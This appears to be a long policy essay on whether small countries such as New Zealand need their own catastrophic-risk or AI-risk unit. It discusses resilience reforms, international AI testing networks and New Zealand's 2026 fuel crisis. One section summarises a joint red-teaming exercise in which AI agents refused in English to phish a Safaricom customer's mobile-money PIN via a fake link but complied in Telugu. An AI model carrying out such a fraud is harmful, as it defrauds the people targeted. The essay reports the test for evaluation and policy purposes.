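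Later progress has been less clear. The Cabinet Office had promised to publish its expectations of lead departments by the end of 2025. In June 2026 a minister, Angela Eagle, told MPs that updated guidance would appear that year (Hansard, *National Resilience Planning*, 2026). If this was the same document, it was by then about six months late. In July the UK Resilience Academy, part of the Cabinet Office, issued new standards for senior officials on preparing for crises, but they have no legal force (Markson, *Senior officials asked to upskill on resilience competencies*, 2026).

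Even the system's defenders therefore concluded that a lead department needs help from the centre when a crisis spreads to every sector. Chisholm had said in 2022 that a long crisis puts a "terrific amount of strain" on a single department. A severe AI failure could easily cause such a crisis. The British changes address much of the complaint about coordination, but it is still unclear whether anyone at the centre has the time and independence to look for risks that departments have missed.

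### Preparing for a crisis that nobody predicted

Wormald also argued at the 2022 hearing that no government can write a plan for every disaster, so it needs institutions that work well enough to cope with a surprise, as well as plans. Britain set up support for people's jobs within three and a half weeks of its first lockdown because it already had capable tax and benefits systems. Chisholm recalled that officials processed 140,000 benefit applications online in one evening.

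A small country could take this as a reason to spend NZ$25 million on payment systems, hospital capacity or cyber security rather than analysts. Improving these would help every day, whereas a plan for a particular AI disaster may be wrong in every detail.

But Hillier pointed out that the government had bought its digital systems to give people a better service, not to prepare for an emergency. The systems happened to suit this one. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* found that Britain had plans for influenza but was not ready for a pandemic like Covid-19, and had not learned important lessons from its own exercises. Capable institutions may also fail together if they all depend on the same software. Someone still has to check whether they do, although a few analysts in central government might be enough.

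### Officials who do several jobs

The smallest countries rarely have a team of specialists to put in either an existing department or a new unit. One official may write the climate policy, represent the country at international meetings and keep the disaster plan up to date. Researchers who study public administration in small states regard this as normal and have found both advantages and dangers in it.

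Tiina Randma-Liiv, an Estonian scholar of public administration, described in *Small States and Bureaucracy* (2002) how small administrations have fewer specialised posts and so need people who can do many things. They also rely more on informal contact, since officials tend to know one another, and this can make coordination quick. For example, an official who handles both fuel and food can see, without a committee, that a fuel shortage will cause a food shortage. Some of the problems that Boyd and Wilson found in New Zealand, such as departments not comparing their risks, may be milder where a dozen people run most of the government.

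The same habits can do harm. Randma-Liiv warned that such organisations come to depend on particular people, so when someone resigns, nobody may be ready to take over. Charles Farrugia's *The Special Working Environment of Senior Administrators in Small States* (1993) described how personal and family ties can distort or block official decisions. In *Democracy in Small States* (2018), Jack Corbett and Wouter Veenendaal found that citizens have unusually direct access to politicians, but that personal politics also encourages favours and leaves governments with few effective checks.

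An official with four jobs will usually do the work due this week, so planning for a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter, which has no deadline, gets put off. It is also hard to tell a minister that the pandemic plan is poor if its author is a close colleague or a cousin. A small unit would have the same problem, since its analysts would live in the same community and might need jobs in the departments they had criticised.

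Much of this research relies on case studies and on the experience of people who have worked in such governments. It explains how personal ties can help or hurt, but does not measure which effect is larger. It is also less relevant to New Zealand or Singapore, whose public services can support many full-time specialists. For a microstate, it suggests reserving a fixed share of one capable official's time for catastrophic risks, with a named deputy, before considering a standing unit.

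### New Zealand's reforms of 2024 and 2025

New Zealand has chosen to repair its existing system. In a November 2024 Cabinet paper released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told ministers that the country had no formal framework for managing national risks before they became crises. After a disaster, the government often improvised by setting up expensive temporary bodies and funds. It also paid for other people's losses, which gave councils and businesses less reason to protect themselves. Luxon cited five official inquiries since 2016 that had criticised the country's approach.

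Ministers approved a framework under which DPMC would lead the work and the prime minister would report to Cabinet every year on whether it was effective and worth its cost. They also noted which agencies would coordinate each risk for the time being. This added a fourth type of role to three that already existed. Cabinet had created a set of lead agencies for major crises in 2011, the national civil defence plan had created another for emergencies in 2015, and the national security strategy of 2023 had coordinating agencies for each main security issue.

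In his September 2025 paper, Luxon admitted that significant risks could go unmanaged and blamed these overlapping roles for confusion and delay during crises. According to DPMC, Cabinet agreed to replace the four roles with two. A Strategic Coordination Agency directs long-term work across government to reduce a particular risk. A Lead Agency prepares for the crisis, including through plans and exercises, and runs the response if it happens. DPMC decides which agency has which role.

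Cabinet also created a National Resilience Board, chaired by the chief executive of DPMC, to oversee all national risks and advise ministers, with an emphasis on long-term resilience. The Ministry for the Environment became responsible for overseeing efforts to reduce the risk from natural hazards.

The change would help if a warning came from abroad about AI and dangerous viruses. Previously, each ministry might have left the warning to another. With the change, one agency should be responsible for coordinating the work on pandemics. If the warning also concerned terrorism, which might belong to a different agency, the board could decide who should act. A small country can make this kind of change quickly, without recruiting a new team of scientists.

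Supporters of a unit can answer that the problem Luxon identified is evidence against his solution. New Zealand had had lead agencies of one kind or another since at least 2011, and risks still went unmanaged. A new board may also do no better than the Hazard Risk Board, which did not meet when Covid-19 arrived. Cabinet's decisions in September 2025 set out who was responsible but did not add any analysts, and an agency can coordinate work on AI without knowing how dangerous the latest models are.

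The reforms are recent, so it is too early to say they have failed. Luxon's promise of a yearly report to Cabinet offers a way to judge them. The case for a separate unit becomes weaker if the reports show that agencies have found new risks, changed their plans and dropped measures that do not work, and stronger if they mainly list meetings and frameworks. Publishing the reports would let outsiders judge the reforms too.

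### When adoption of AI comes first

Some governments have a different reason not to create a unit. They think their country's main problem with AI is using too little of it. New Zealand took this position in its first AI strategy, published in July 2025. Shane Reti, then the minister for science, innovation and technology, gave the reasons in *Going for Growth* (2025), a Cabinet paper from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE).

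New Zealand was the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without such a strategy. In one survey, 68% of its small and medium-sized businesses had no plans to look into AI or invest in it. Accenture and Microsoft forecast that generative AI could add up to $75 billion to the economy by 2038. Reti concluded that businesses were the best judges of how to use AI and that government should take a "light touch". Existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights would apply, and ministers would amend them where necessary rather than pass a separate AI law.

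This is a serious argument for a small country, which has little influence over how companies abroad build AI but can help its own firms use it. If this makes the country richer, it can afford better hospitals and stronger infrastructure. The country may also have only a few officials who understand AI well, and assigning them to study catastrophic risks would leave them less time for other work, such as helping hospitals choose safe diagnostic systems.

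The forecast warrants some caution because Microsoft sells AI and Accenture sells advice on using it. Even so, NZ$25 million a year is tiny compared with a possible gain of that size, so a country could pay for both a unit and a programme to promote AI. The two would compete mainly for skilled people and ministers' attention.

A light touch is also about how a government regulates, and a unit that only studies risks would not regulate anyone. Reti's list of problems included slow adoption, low public trust, worries about intellectual property, and the loss of skilled workers, but not the misuse of powerful models or a large accidental failure. A government could follow his approach to business in full and still want to know how likely such misuse or failure is.

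The Privacy Commissioner, an independent official who agreed that the country did not yet need a specific AI law, made the most telling objection. In a comment included in the Cabinet paper, the commissioner argued that the strategy described AI's benefits well but missed the chance to consider its risks fully. The commissioner cited a survey in which four out of five New Zealanders thought current AI regulation was inadequate. If people avoid AI because they do not trust it, careful public work on its risks may also speed up its use.

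An existing department could analyse these risks. But a ministry responsible for increasing AI use is poorly placed to do so alone, since finding that a popular system is dangerous would make its own targets harder to meet. A government without a separate unit would do better to give the analysis to another department.

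## The case for sharing the work with other countries

A government that wants neither a new unit nor more analysts in its departments can share the work with other countries, or use what they publish. Supporters note that a frontier model is much the same in Wellington as in London. Schwab and colleagues point out that a developer's choice of training data and safety measures determines whether a model can generate sexual images of children, wherever people can use it. If British testers have already found that a model helps amateurs make a virus, a New Zealand team would learn little by running the same test.

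Repeating tests also wastes scarce specialists. If twenty governments each assign five people to test one model for the same hacking ability, a hundred experts answer one question when they could answer twenty by dividing the work. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) makes this case for cooperation, but warns that cooperation also takes staff time and possibly money. Bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 already compete for the time of the few officials who understand AI. In a small country, sending someone to a meeting may take away the only person who could do the analysis at home.

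### The international network and its joint tests

The main body for sharing this work is a network of AI safety institutes and similar government offices, launched in 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore is the only small country in the network, and New Zealand is not a member. A small country also cannot assume that it could join. Germany and Italy signed the network's founding statement, but neither is a member in its own right.

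The network has published three joint testing exercises. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, in July 2025, which dealt with AI agents. Britain led the tests of hacking ability, and Singapore led those on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For Singapore's part, members took tasks from public test sets, rewrote them so that an agent had to act and not just chat, and translated them into eight languages. Singapore then gave the tasks to two models in a simulated setting, where an agent could appear to send money without sending any. Two other models graded the results, and people who knew each language made their own assessments.

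Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks. In one, the agent had to pose as a worker at Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and get a customer to change the PIN of a mobile money account through a fake link. Both agents refused when the request was in English and complied when it was in Telugu, a language spoken in southern India. India is not a member, so Canada's institute supplied the Telugu translation. One small country would be unlikely to find this weakness alone, because the test needed a Kenyan fraud, Singapore's testing platform and Canada's Telugu speakers.

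The members did not share the work equally. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, classified each member's role in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU ran some tests of their own, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada did. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the pattern, and either country may have chosen its role.

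Even so, a country that supplies only translations and tasks may be unable to repeat the test when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues therefore propose conditions for fairer exercises. Each member would lead at least one type of risk, including its scoring, and would get direct access to the models and computing power on written terms lasting several years. Members could also publish separately and keep the tools they helped build. These conditions would suit a country like New Zealand, but it would need people who could use the access.

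The United States did not take part in that exercise, and the network has changed since. In December 2025 the UK government announced that Britain would coordinate the network, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that no longer includes the word "safety". Two months later NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. By November 2026 Adan and colleagues had found no published joint exercise later than the one on agents.

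The network is still active, however. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, which explains how to choose tests, compare results and draw out a model's full abilities, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A small country can use the guide without being a member, but its ministers mostly need test results, which the guide doesn't provide.

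### Reports, software and guidance that anyone can use

A good summary of the evidence is the easiest thing for a government with no experts of its own to borrow. An international team of scientists led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the best-known one, the *International AI Safety Report*. Its 2025 edition divided the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning those that come from AI's wider effects on society.

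Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, show how a region can build on such a report. They kept the three categories and filled them with African examples. They classed the altered audio clips and automated accounts that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election as malicious use. They classed the loss of call-centre and other outsourced jobs, on which several African economies had been relying, as a systemic risk. The categories took them little effort because others had already worked them out, but the examples required people who knew the region.

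Software is also easy to share. Britain's institute has released Inspect, an open-source program that gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. A university team in a small country can download it and add its own tasks, such as tasks in a local language, without building a testing system. The team still has to pay for access to the models, and can normally test only those already on the market.

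Singapore and Rwanda produced the *AI Playbook for Small States* and introduced it at the United Nations in September 2024. It collects examples of national AI policy from members of the Digital Forum of Small States, which Singapore started in 2022 so that officials in charge of digital policy could exchange views. The examples cover AI adoption, governance and safety, and effects on society, according to *Our Digital Future* by IMDA, Singapore's digital development agency. A summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States*, lists limited funding and small domestic markets among the difficulties that such countries face.

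The playbook could save an official in a microstate months of work on a national AI strategy. It is less useful for analysing catastrophic risks, because it is a collection of other governments' policies, which don't show how likely a disaster is or how badly a particular country would suffer.

Shared reporting of incidents could help more. If an AI agent damages a bank's systems in one country, banks elsewhere should hear about it before the same thing happens to them. But in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference in China, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes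 international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

A small country would gain a lot from such a scheme, because it will see too few serious incidents of its own to learn much from them. It would also have to report its own incidents, so someone at home would need to collect them.

### Regional institutes

Neighbouring countries could also set up a joint institute. Segun and colleagues proposed this for Africa in 2025. They found that only 11 of the 41 African countries in a global index of responsible AI showed any sign of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The continent also had less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, a shortage that few African governments could fix alone and that made it hard for African groups to run large automated tests on frontier models.

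The proposed institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. It would also help national regulators and set up local teams for particular problems, such as disinformation. The proposal also includes a warning system that works in at least 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum with a mandate of ten years or more. The forum would draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states.

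Negotiating together may be the most valuable part of sharing the work for the smallest members. A company can ignore a request for safety information from a country of one million people, but it would find it harder to ignore one from the whole continent. A shared institute could also offer specialists a career, while a small ministry might have only one job for them.

Segun and colleagues look to companies and non-profit organisations to fund their proposed institute, but they do not give a budget, and money from AI companies could compromise an institute that tests their products. They also do not explain how the institute would choose between its members' priorities. If it served 55 countries, it might reasonably start with election disinformation in the largest ones, and a small island state would still have no one to study its port.

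One country may also move faster than its region. In 2025, Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere in Africa. By late 2026, Adan and colleagues had described a Kenyan institute with a permanent team and a mandate of several years, though they found no public record that it had dedicated computing power. But Kenya has more than 50 million people, so its example is little help to the continent's smallest states.

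The European Union already has a regional body of this kind, the AI Office, which evaluates general-purpose models for risks to the whole bloc, so Malta and Luxembourg do not each have to. In 2024 CFG doubted that the office was suited to the work, because more than 100 days after its launch it had not hired a head of its AI safety unit or a chief scientist. France belongs to the international network separately from the EU, so it evidently wants its own capacity as well, which smaller members may be unable to afford.

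Nordic and Baltic countries have worked together on related problems. Norway and Finland hosted the online leaders' meeting at which Wong made his proposal, and Estonia hosts NATO's centre for cooperation on cyber defence, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. The Estonian centre shows that a small country can host an international body of specialists, though neither the centre nor the meeting is a regional AI institute. Pacific or Caribbean microstates could host a similar body for AI, perhaps with each government sending one person.

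Regional bodies work less well when their members disagree about the great powers. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, while the United States leads an AI coalition called Pax Silica. In September 2026 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had no common position on either, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). Singapore therefore had to consider China's invitation on its own, and needed officials who could judge what the country would gain or lose by joining.

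The same month, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a UN framework convention on AI safety, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). Balakrishnan wanted common testing standards and perhaps a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). If such an institution were open to every UN member, it could serve countries that the current network leaves out. But it does not exist yet, and a government cannot count on it being created.

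### Why each country is tempted to let others pay

Research that makes AI safer everywhere is a public good, so a small country may be strongly tempted to free ride on research that other countries fund.

Suppose that each of twenty small countries could spend $1 million on testing AI models, and that each payment would prevent $100 million of expected harm worldwide. Each country would have suffered 0.1% of that harm, so one payment saves each of them $100,000. If *n* countries pay, a country that pays gains

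*n* × *s* × *b* − *c*

where *s* is its share of the harm (0.1%), *b* the harm that each payment prevents ($100 million) and *c* the cost ($1 million). A country that does not pay gains *n* × *s* × *b*, without the cost.

| Who pays | Net gain for one of the countries |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 |
| Only this country | −$0.9 million |
| All twenty | $1 million |
| The other nineteen, but not this country | $1.9 million |

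The country is $900,000 better off if it does not pay, whatever the others do. If all twenty countries reason this way, nobody pays, and each misses a gain of $1 million. The world then suffers $2 billion of harm that $20 million would have prevented. The example assumes that the twentieth payment achieves as much as the first, which favours the case for cooperation.

Larger countries have more reason to act alone. A country that would suffer 20% of the harm saves $20 million for each $1 million it spends, so it will pay for the tests even if nobody helps. Britain and the United States need to know, for their own protection, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a small country can often rely on them to check.

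The gaps appear where no large country has much at stake. Britain has little reason to test whether an AI agent working in Samoan will commit fraud, or to study how an AI failure at one shipping company would affect the islands it supplies. If every small country waits for someone else to do this work, it may never get done.

A small country can usually leave general testing of frontier models to others, but it should pay to find out how those models could harm it in particular. Its own people get nearly all the benefit of that local work, as they do with reserves of fuel and food, so the free-rider argument does not justify leaving it to other countries.

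Countries can also discourage free riding by sharing some results only with contributors. Contributions can be small. Kenya's ten fraud tasks probably took far less work than running the exercise, but they exposed a weakness that the public test sets might have missed. Another small country could offer a test in a rare language or one based on its own payment system.

### What partners may keep back

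Some of the most useful information is also the least likely to reach a small country. Thurnherr considers what information the British and American institutes should give to the international network in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). Thurnherr suggests sorting information that would be beneficial to share into three groups, based on whether it is commercially sensitive and whether a leak would help someone misuse AI or build more capable systems.

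| Thurnherr's advice | Type of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for testing and for managing risk; testing software such as Inspect; definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research; forecasts of AI abilities and risks; detailed testing methods; test results shared after a model's release |
| Do not share with the network by default | Test results shared before a model's release; access to unreleased models; companies' trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

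A small country could therefore get the software and standards easily, but might learn that a model was dangerous only after its own citizens had started using it. Thurnherr acknowledges that the institutes could share the most sensitive material with specific trusted allies. New Zealand, which belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with both countries, is more likely than most countries to receive it.

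There are sensible reasons for this caution. Companies may stop cooperating with an institute that passes on their secrets, and a detailed account of how testers got a model to give dangerous help could guide a criminal. Even Canada's institute, which argues that evaluators should be as open as possible, would withhold test data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, according to UK AISI. A small country could argue that it does not need those details. For many decisions, such as whether hospitals should stop using a model, a warning from a trusted institute would be enough.

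But a partner may become less willing to give such warnings. A new government there could change its institute's priorities, or a trade dispute could lead the partner to share less. Thurnherr recognises that members might leave the network and that the advice on sharing would then need to change. A small country with no analysts of its own would be slow to notice that the warnings had become less frequent or less frank.

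Another danger is that everyone repeats the same mistake. Thurnherr warns that avoiding all duplication could produce a research "monoculture", with no second team to catch the first one's errors. In the agent tests, the models that graded the agents on tasks in Telugu disagreed with human graders in 35% to 40% of cases. If every member had relied on the automated grades, they would all have had the same wrong results. Some repetition is therefore worthwhile, particularly where the test has not been tried in local conditions.

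### Why borrowed results need local experts

A foreign test can show that an AI model can break into a certain kind of control software, but not whether New Zealand's grid uses that software. The people who know what the grid uses may never read the foreign report, so someone has to combine the two facts.

Borrowed results are also easy to misread. On average, the two agents behaved safely less often in Telugu than in English, by about 25% for one model and 10% for the other. Part of the difference came from incompetence, because in some of the tests an agent also failed if it could not use its tools properly. In the tests on sensitive information, such technical failures accounted for about 14% of one model's Telugu tasks, compared with 1.3% in English. The Safaricom example supports the view that the models were also more willing to cause harm in Telugu, but an official might wrongly assume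 that this explained the whole difference. The distinction matters because a government might restrict a model that was too willing to commit fraud, but avoid buying one that did not work well in its language.

Supporters of sharing can accept all this and still oppose a full unit. One or two people who understand AI could explain foreign results to ministers and ask local companies about their systems. Boyd and Wilson's unit would also compare AI with other catastrophic risks, look for dangers that nobody abroad had studied and run exercises. Even a country that borrows nearly all its analysis needs someone who can understand it, so the disagreement is about whether it needs this extra work too.

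### The least that sharing requires

At a minimum, a country needs a named official whose job includes receiving findings from abroad, and a deputy who can take over. The official needs regular contact with the people who run the country's electricity, payments and hospitals, and a direct route to a minister for urgent warnings. To receive confidential results from allies, the official also needs a security clearance and a safe place to keep them.

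Someone must also be able to check the technical side. This person should know what a test measured and be able to run a simple one with software such as Inspect. They could work at a university under a contract that lets the government call on them quickly. France's institute has published advice for evaluators with limited resources that suits this arrangement. The institute recommends first identifying the decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then running a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

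Small tests can be cheap. Adan and colleagues describe a Ugandan group, Sunbird AI, that studied speech recognition using about 20 hours on advanced AI chips, and South African researchers who tested how well models recognise sentiment in local languages. The South African team used university computers and some rented computing time, with no outside funding. Neither study tested for catastrophic risks, which can be much harder, but both suggest that a small country could afford to check how a model behaves in its own language, provided it has people who know how.

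In New Zealand, this minimum might mean two or three officials in an existing department and a contract with a university. A microstate might manage with one part-time official and a technical expert shared with its neighbours. A government can test the arrangement by checking how long a recent warning from a foreign institute took to reach a minister and whether anyone had worked out what it meant for the country.

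## Whether a small country's own analysis changes decisions

A warning can reach a minister promptly without changing any decision. This matters most to supporters of a dedicated unit, because the unit would have no powers of its own. A small country's own analysis might improve its domestic preparations, persuade AI companies to share models with it before release, or influence other governments. The best evidence is about domestic preparations, because New Zealand has published many of the papers in which officials and ministers discussed its fuel supply before and during the 2026 Hormuz crisis.

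### What New Zealand knew about its fuel supply

The oil refinery at Marsden Point, which had produced around 70% of New Zealand's fuel, closed in April 2022. Since then the country has imported its petrol, diesel and jet fuel already refined, mostly from Asia, according to MBIE's *Fuel Security Plan* (2025). Diesel matters most because trucks, farm machinery and emergency generators run on it. In October 2022 Cabinet agreed to make importers hold enough diesel for 21 days of normal use. It also planned to buy 70 million litres of diesel as a government reserve, which would add another week's supply.

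The following year, Boyd and Wilson published a report on how New Zealand could prepare for global catastrophes. Its most urgent recommendation was a full national risk assessment. Boyd and Wilson recalled in 2026 that the second was an updated National Fuel Plan, which would work out how much fuel each critical sector needed and how to supply it.

By then the government had changed. In May 2024 Shane Jones, the associate energy minister, asked Cabinet to stop work on the reserve. The diesel would cost NZ$84 million to buy and NZ$10–12 million a year to store and manage, and there was no capital funding for it. In his paper to Cabinet, MBIE's *Reserve Diesel and Wider Fuel Resilience Work* (2024), Jones also wrote that a 21-day stock left the country at "an unacceptable level of risk" and warned that stopping work could prolong the danger until 2028. He announced the decision that June, according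 to Channel Infrastructure's *Government announcement on reserve diesel stock procurement* (2024).

In the paper, Jones explained why one more week of diesel was worth having. If the government immediately cut use to a quarter of normal, a normal day's supply would last four days, so an extra week's supply would keep essential services going for another month. The table shows the same calculation for the strictest Covid-19 lockdown, when diesel use fell to 30–40% of normal.

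| Diesel use | How long a 21-day stock lasts | How long a 28-day stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 21 days | 28 days |
| Lockdown level (30% to 40% of normal) | 53 to 70 days | 70 to 93 days |
| Rationed to a quarter of normal | 84 days | 112 days |

The government then commissioned Envisory and Castalia's *Fuel security study*, which came out in February 2025. According to MBIE's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), the study found that 21 days of diesel might not be enough. The fuel company Z Energy estimated that if supplies from Southeast Asia stopped, it would take at least 49 days to get fuel from somewhere else. At normal use, a 21-day stock would run out at least four weeks before the replacement fuel arrived. Even with lockdown-level use, it might last only a few days past that point.

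The study estimated that an extra week of diesel would cost NZ$27.5 million a year, or about 0.7 cents a litre if importers passed the cost on to customers. It also estimated that an event that halved the country's fuel supply would cost the economy NZ$1.5 billion. If the extra week prevented a quarter of that loss, it would save NZ$375 million per event and pay for itself if such events happened more often than about once every 14 years. The one-quarter figure is only an assumption. A minister could reasonably have decided for or against the extra week based on these figures.

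But the study did not model the economic effects of the worst case, 90 days without any fuel deliveries, because the damage would probably go well beyond fuel. MBIE also could not put a value on keeping essential services running during a severe shortage. A catastrophic risk unit would exist to estimate such losses, and including them might have made the case for the reserve much stronger.

In 2025 officials and Jones backed a rule requiring larger importers to hold 28 days of diesel from July 2028. This was close to what Jones had said he preferred in May 2024, before the study began, so the study seems mainly to have supported an existing preference. The main new element, leaving out smaller importers for now, came from public consultation and the first reports on companies' stocks.

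### Warnings in the year before the crisis

In July 2025, after a twelve-day conflict between Israel and Iran, New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) published *NZ economy not immune to conflict in the Middle East* (2025). It noted that about a fifth of the world's oil trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and that the four countries supplying most of New Zealand's fuel bought almost 80% of their crude oil from around the Persian Gulf. Boyd later told Scoop that the ministry had "modelled this exact scenario".

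The ministry's report discussed higher prices, inflation, interest rates and lost exports, but not what New Zealand would do if fuel tankers stopped arriving. The ministry concluded that the risks were easing. Given the same facts, someone whose job was to prepare for catastrophes might have asked how long the country's diesel would last.

The Fuel Security Plan followed in November 2025. It scheduled the next update of the National Fuel Plan for 2027 and promised a review of the 1981 law that allows the government to ration petrol and diesel. It also committed officials to seeking assurances from fuel-exporting countries that they would keep selling to New Zealand during a disruption.

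The same month, DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment completed *Building New Zealand's Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025), the briefing that Boyd and Wilson criticised for hardly mentioning liquid fuel. It reached Parliament in February 2026. It had a section on solar storms and a short passage on trade that mentioned the war in Ukraine and the blockage of the Suez Canal.

The omission of fuel is weak evidence that the government had neglected the issue, though it looks bad in hindsight because the crisis began within weeks. Long-term briefings of this kind are not government policy, and MBIE had been working on fuel throughout. The omission matters more as a sign that nobody had brought the work together. A hospital manager who read the country's main public document on resilience would have learned very little about what to do without diesel, although it covered solar storms at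 length.

### What the government did in the crisis

On 17 March 2026, with conflict disrupting shipping through the strait, officials were still asking ministers to agree on when to tighten controls. MBIE's *Fuel mitigation scenarios and triggers* (2026) suggested stronger measures if less than 15 days' supply of petrol or diesel was on its way to New Zealand, and stronger ones still below 10 days. Ships from Asian refineries take 16 or 17 days to arrive, so anything under 15 days meant that stocks were probably about to fall. The paper also acknowledged that the existing National Fuel Plan did not rank the customers who should get fuel first.

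That plan dated from 2024, the year after Boyd and Wilson had asked for one that included quantities. It listed 14 types of critical customer but gave no volumes or order of priority, according to the newsletter article *Every country in our supply chain*. If diesel ran short, hospitals, farms and supermarkets would all have a claim to it, and officials would have to choose between them during the emergency.

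Officials began to fill the gap within a week. A Cabinet paper released with MBIE's *Cover briefing for Cabinet Paper* (2026) divided customers into five bands, from emergency services and hospitals at the top to ordinary motorists at the bottom. It dropped fixed thresholds. Ministers would instead meet and use their judgement if, for example, a country that refined New Zealand's fuel restricted exports. But all the bands needed further testing. In the paper's example, a food delivery truck would have priority, but it was unclear whether its driver could get petrol to drive to work.

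The government published the plan on 27 March, according to MBIE's *Fuel plan to protect economy amid disruption* (2026). It also revived the idea of a diesel reserve. Ministers approved up to NZ$21.6 million to refurbish two storage tanks at Marsden Point, and the work took just over three months, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand activates strategic diesel reserve amid supply risks* (2026). Two years earlier, Jones had told Cabinet that converting tanks takes around two years. These tanks may have needed less work than others, but the difference suggests that the government had lacked urgency and money more than knowledge.

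The new reserve holds about 90 million litres of diesel, more than the one the government had abandoned. Z Energy owns the fuel, and the government decides when to release it. In October ministers extended the arrangement to August 2027 (Xinhua, *New Zealand extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027*, 2026).

Fuel kept arriving. The country had about 40 days of diesel at the end of May, well above the legal minimum, according to Waikato Chamber of Commerce's *Fuel market update for Waikato businesses*. ACT, a free-market party in the governing coalition, called the episode "the crisis that wasn't" and credited the market. Farrar (2026), in *Think how Labour would have dealt with the fuel crisis?*, quoted ACT's argument with approval. On this view, importers found fuel because they could pay the higher price, and more government planning would have added little.

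### Would a unit have made a difference?

A unit would probably not have saved the diesel reserve in 2024. Jones already knew that the stock was too small and told Cabinet so. Wilson similarly told Scoop that New Zealand had lacked "the political will". If that is right, more analysts would have told ministers something they already accepted. A unit might have strengthened the case by estimating the damage from a complete cut-off, but Jones gave lack of money as the reason, and a higher damage estimate would not have provided the funding.

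The failure to rank customers is a better argument for a unit. Ranking them would have cost little, no minister is known to have rejected the idea, and Boyd and Wilson had identified the need three years before. It seems not to have been done because nobody considered it urgent until March 2026. A team that reviewed the plan every year could have pressed MBIE to settle the order and the quantities, and to work out in advance how the driver would get to work.

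Even this is uncertain. According to the Fuel Security Plan, officials already test the National Fuel Plan in a national exercise every year, and those exercises had not produced a ranking. The crisis also didn't show how much harm the lack of a ranking could do, because supplies held up. If a unit had written a perfect ranking in 2024, it might have saved officials a few weeks of work in 2026. Like insurance, the ranking would have been far more useful if the tankers had stopped, so the case for a unit is hard to prove from this episode.

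The fuel case suggests that analysts can make the most difference when a decision is cheap but has been neglected, and the least when ministers understand the danger but don't want to pay. AI risks call for both kinds of decision. It costs little to work out which hospital systems to disconnect first after an AI agent breaks in, while a second electricity control system may cost hundreds of millions.

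### Access to AI models before release

Analysis might also matter if it earned a small country early access to AI models. A government that can test a model before its release can warn its banks and hospitals in time, or ask the developer to fix a fault. Supporters of national institutes often promise such influence. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) argued that an institute would give Australia "a seat at the table" and make it less dependent on others for technical safety work. It warned that stronger countries had used such dependence as leverage in other areas of security. The article was written before Australia had an institute, so it had no evidence that one would bring access.

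The clearest cases of early access are American and British. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would let the American institute examine major new models before and after release. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the American institute early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer, and had let the British institute test unreleased versions of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. These arrangements were voluntary, so the companies could decide how much to share.

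Both institutes had staff who could find faults that the companies had missed, which was surely part of their appeal. But the United States is home to the companies, and Britain is a close ally with a large AI industry. Their experience does not show that an institute would be enough to gain access for a country without these advantages. Membership of the international network does not guarantee access either, given that Thurnherr advises against sharing unreleased models with the network by default.

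An office without testers would have even less to offer. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. A developer has little reason to give an unreleased model to people who cannot test it or keep it secure. This limits the case for the unit Boyd and Wilson proposed, which would mostly read and advise, and would have to get early warnings from an allied institute.

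In 2026 the United States relied more on its legal powers. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. In October Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice. The government had this power because the companies were under its jurisdiction, and a small country cannot gain that jurisdiction by hiring analysts.

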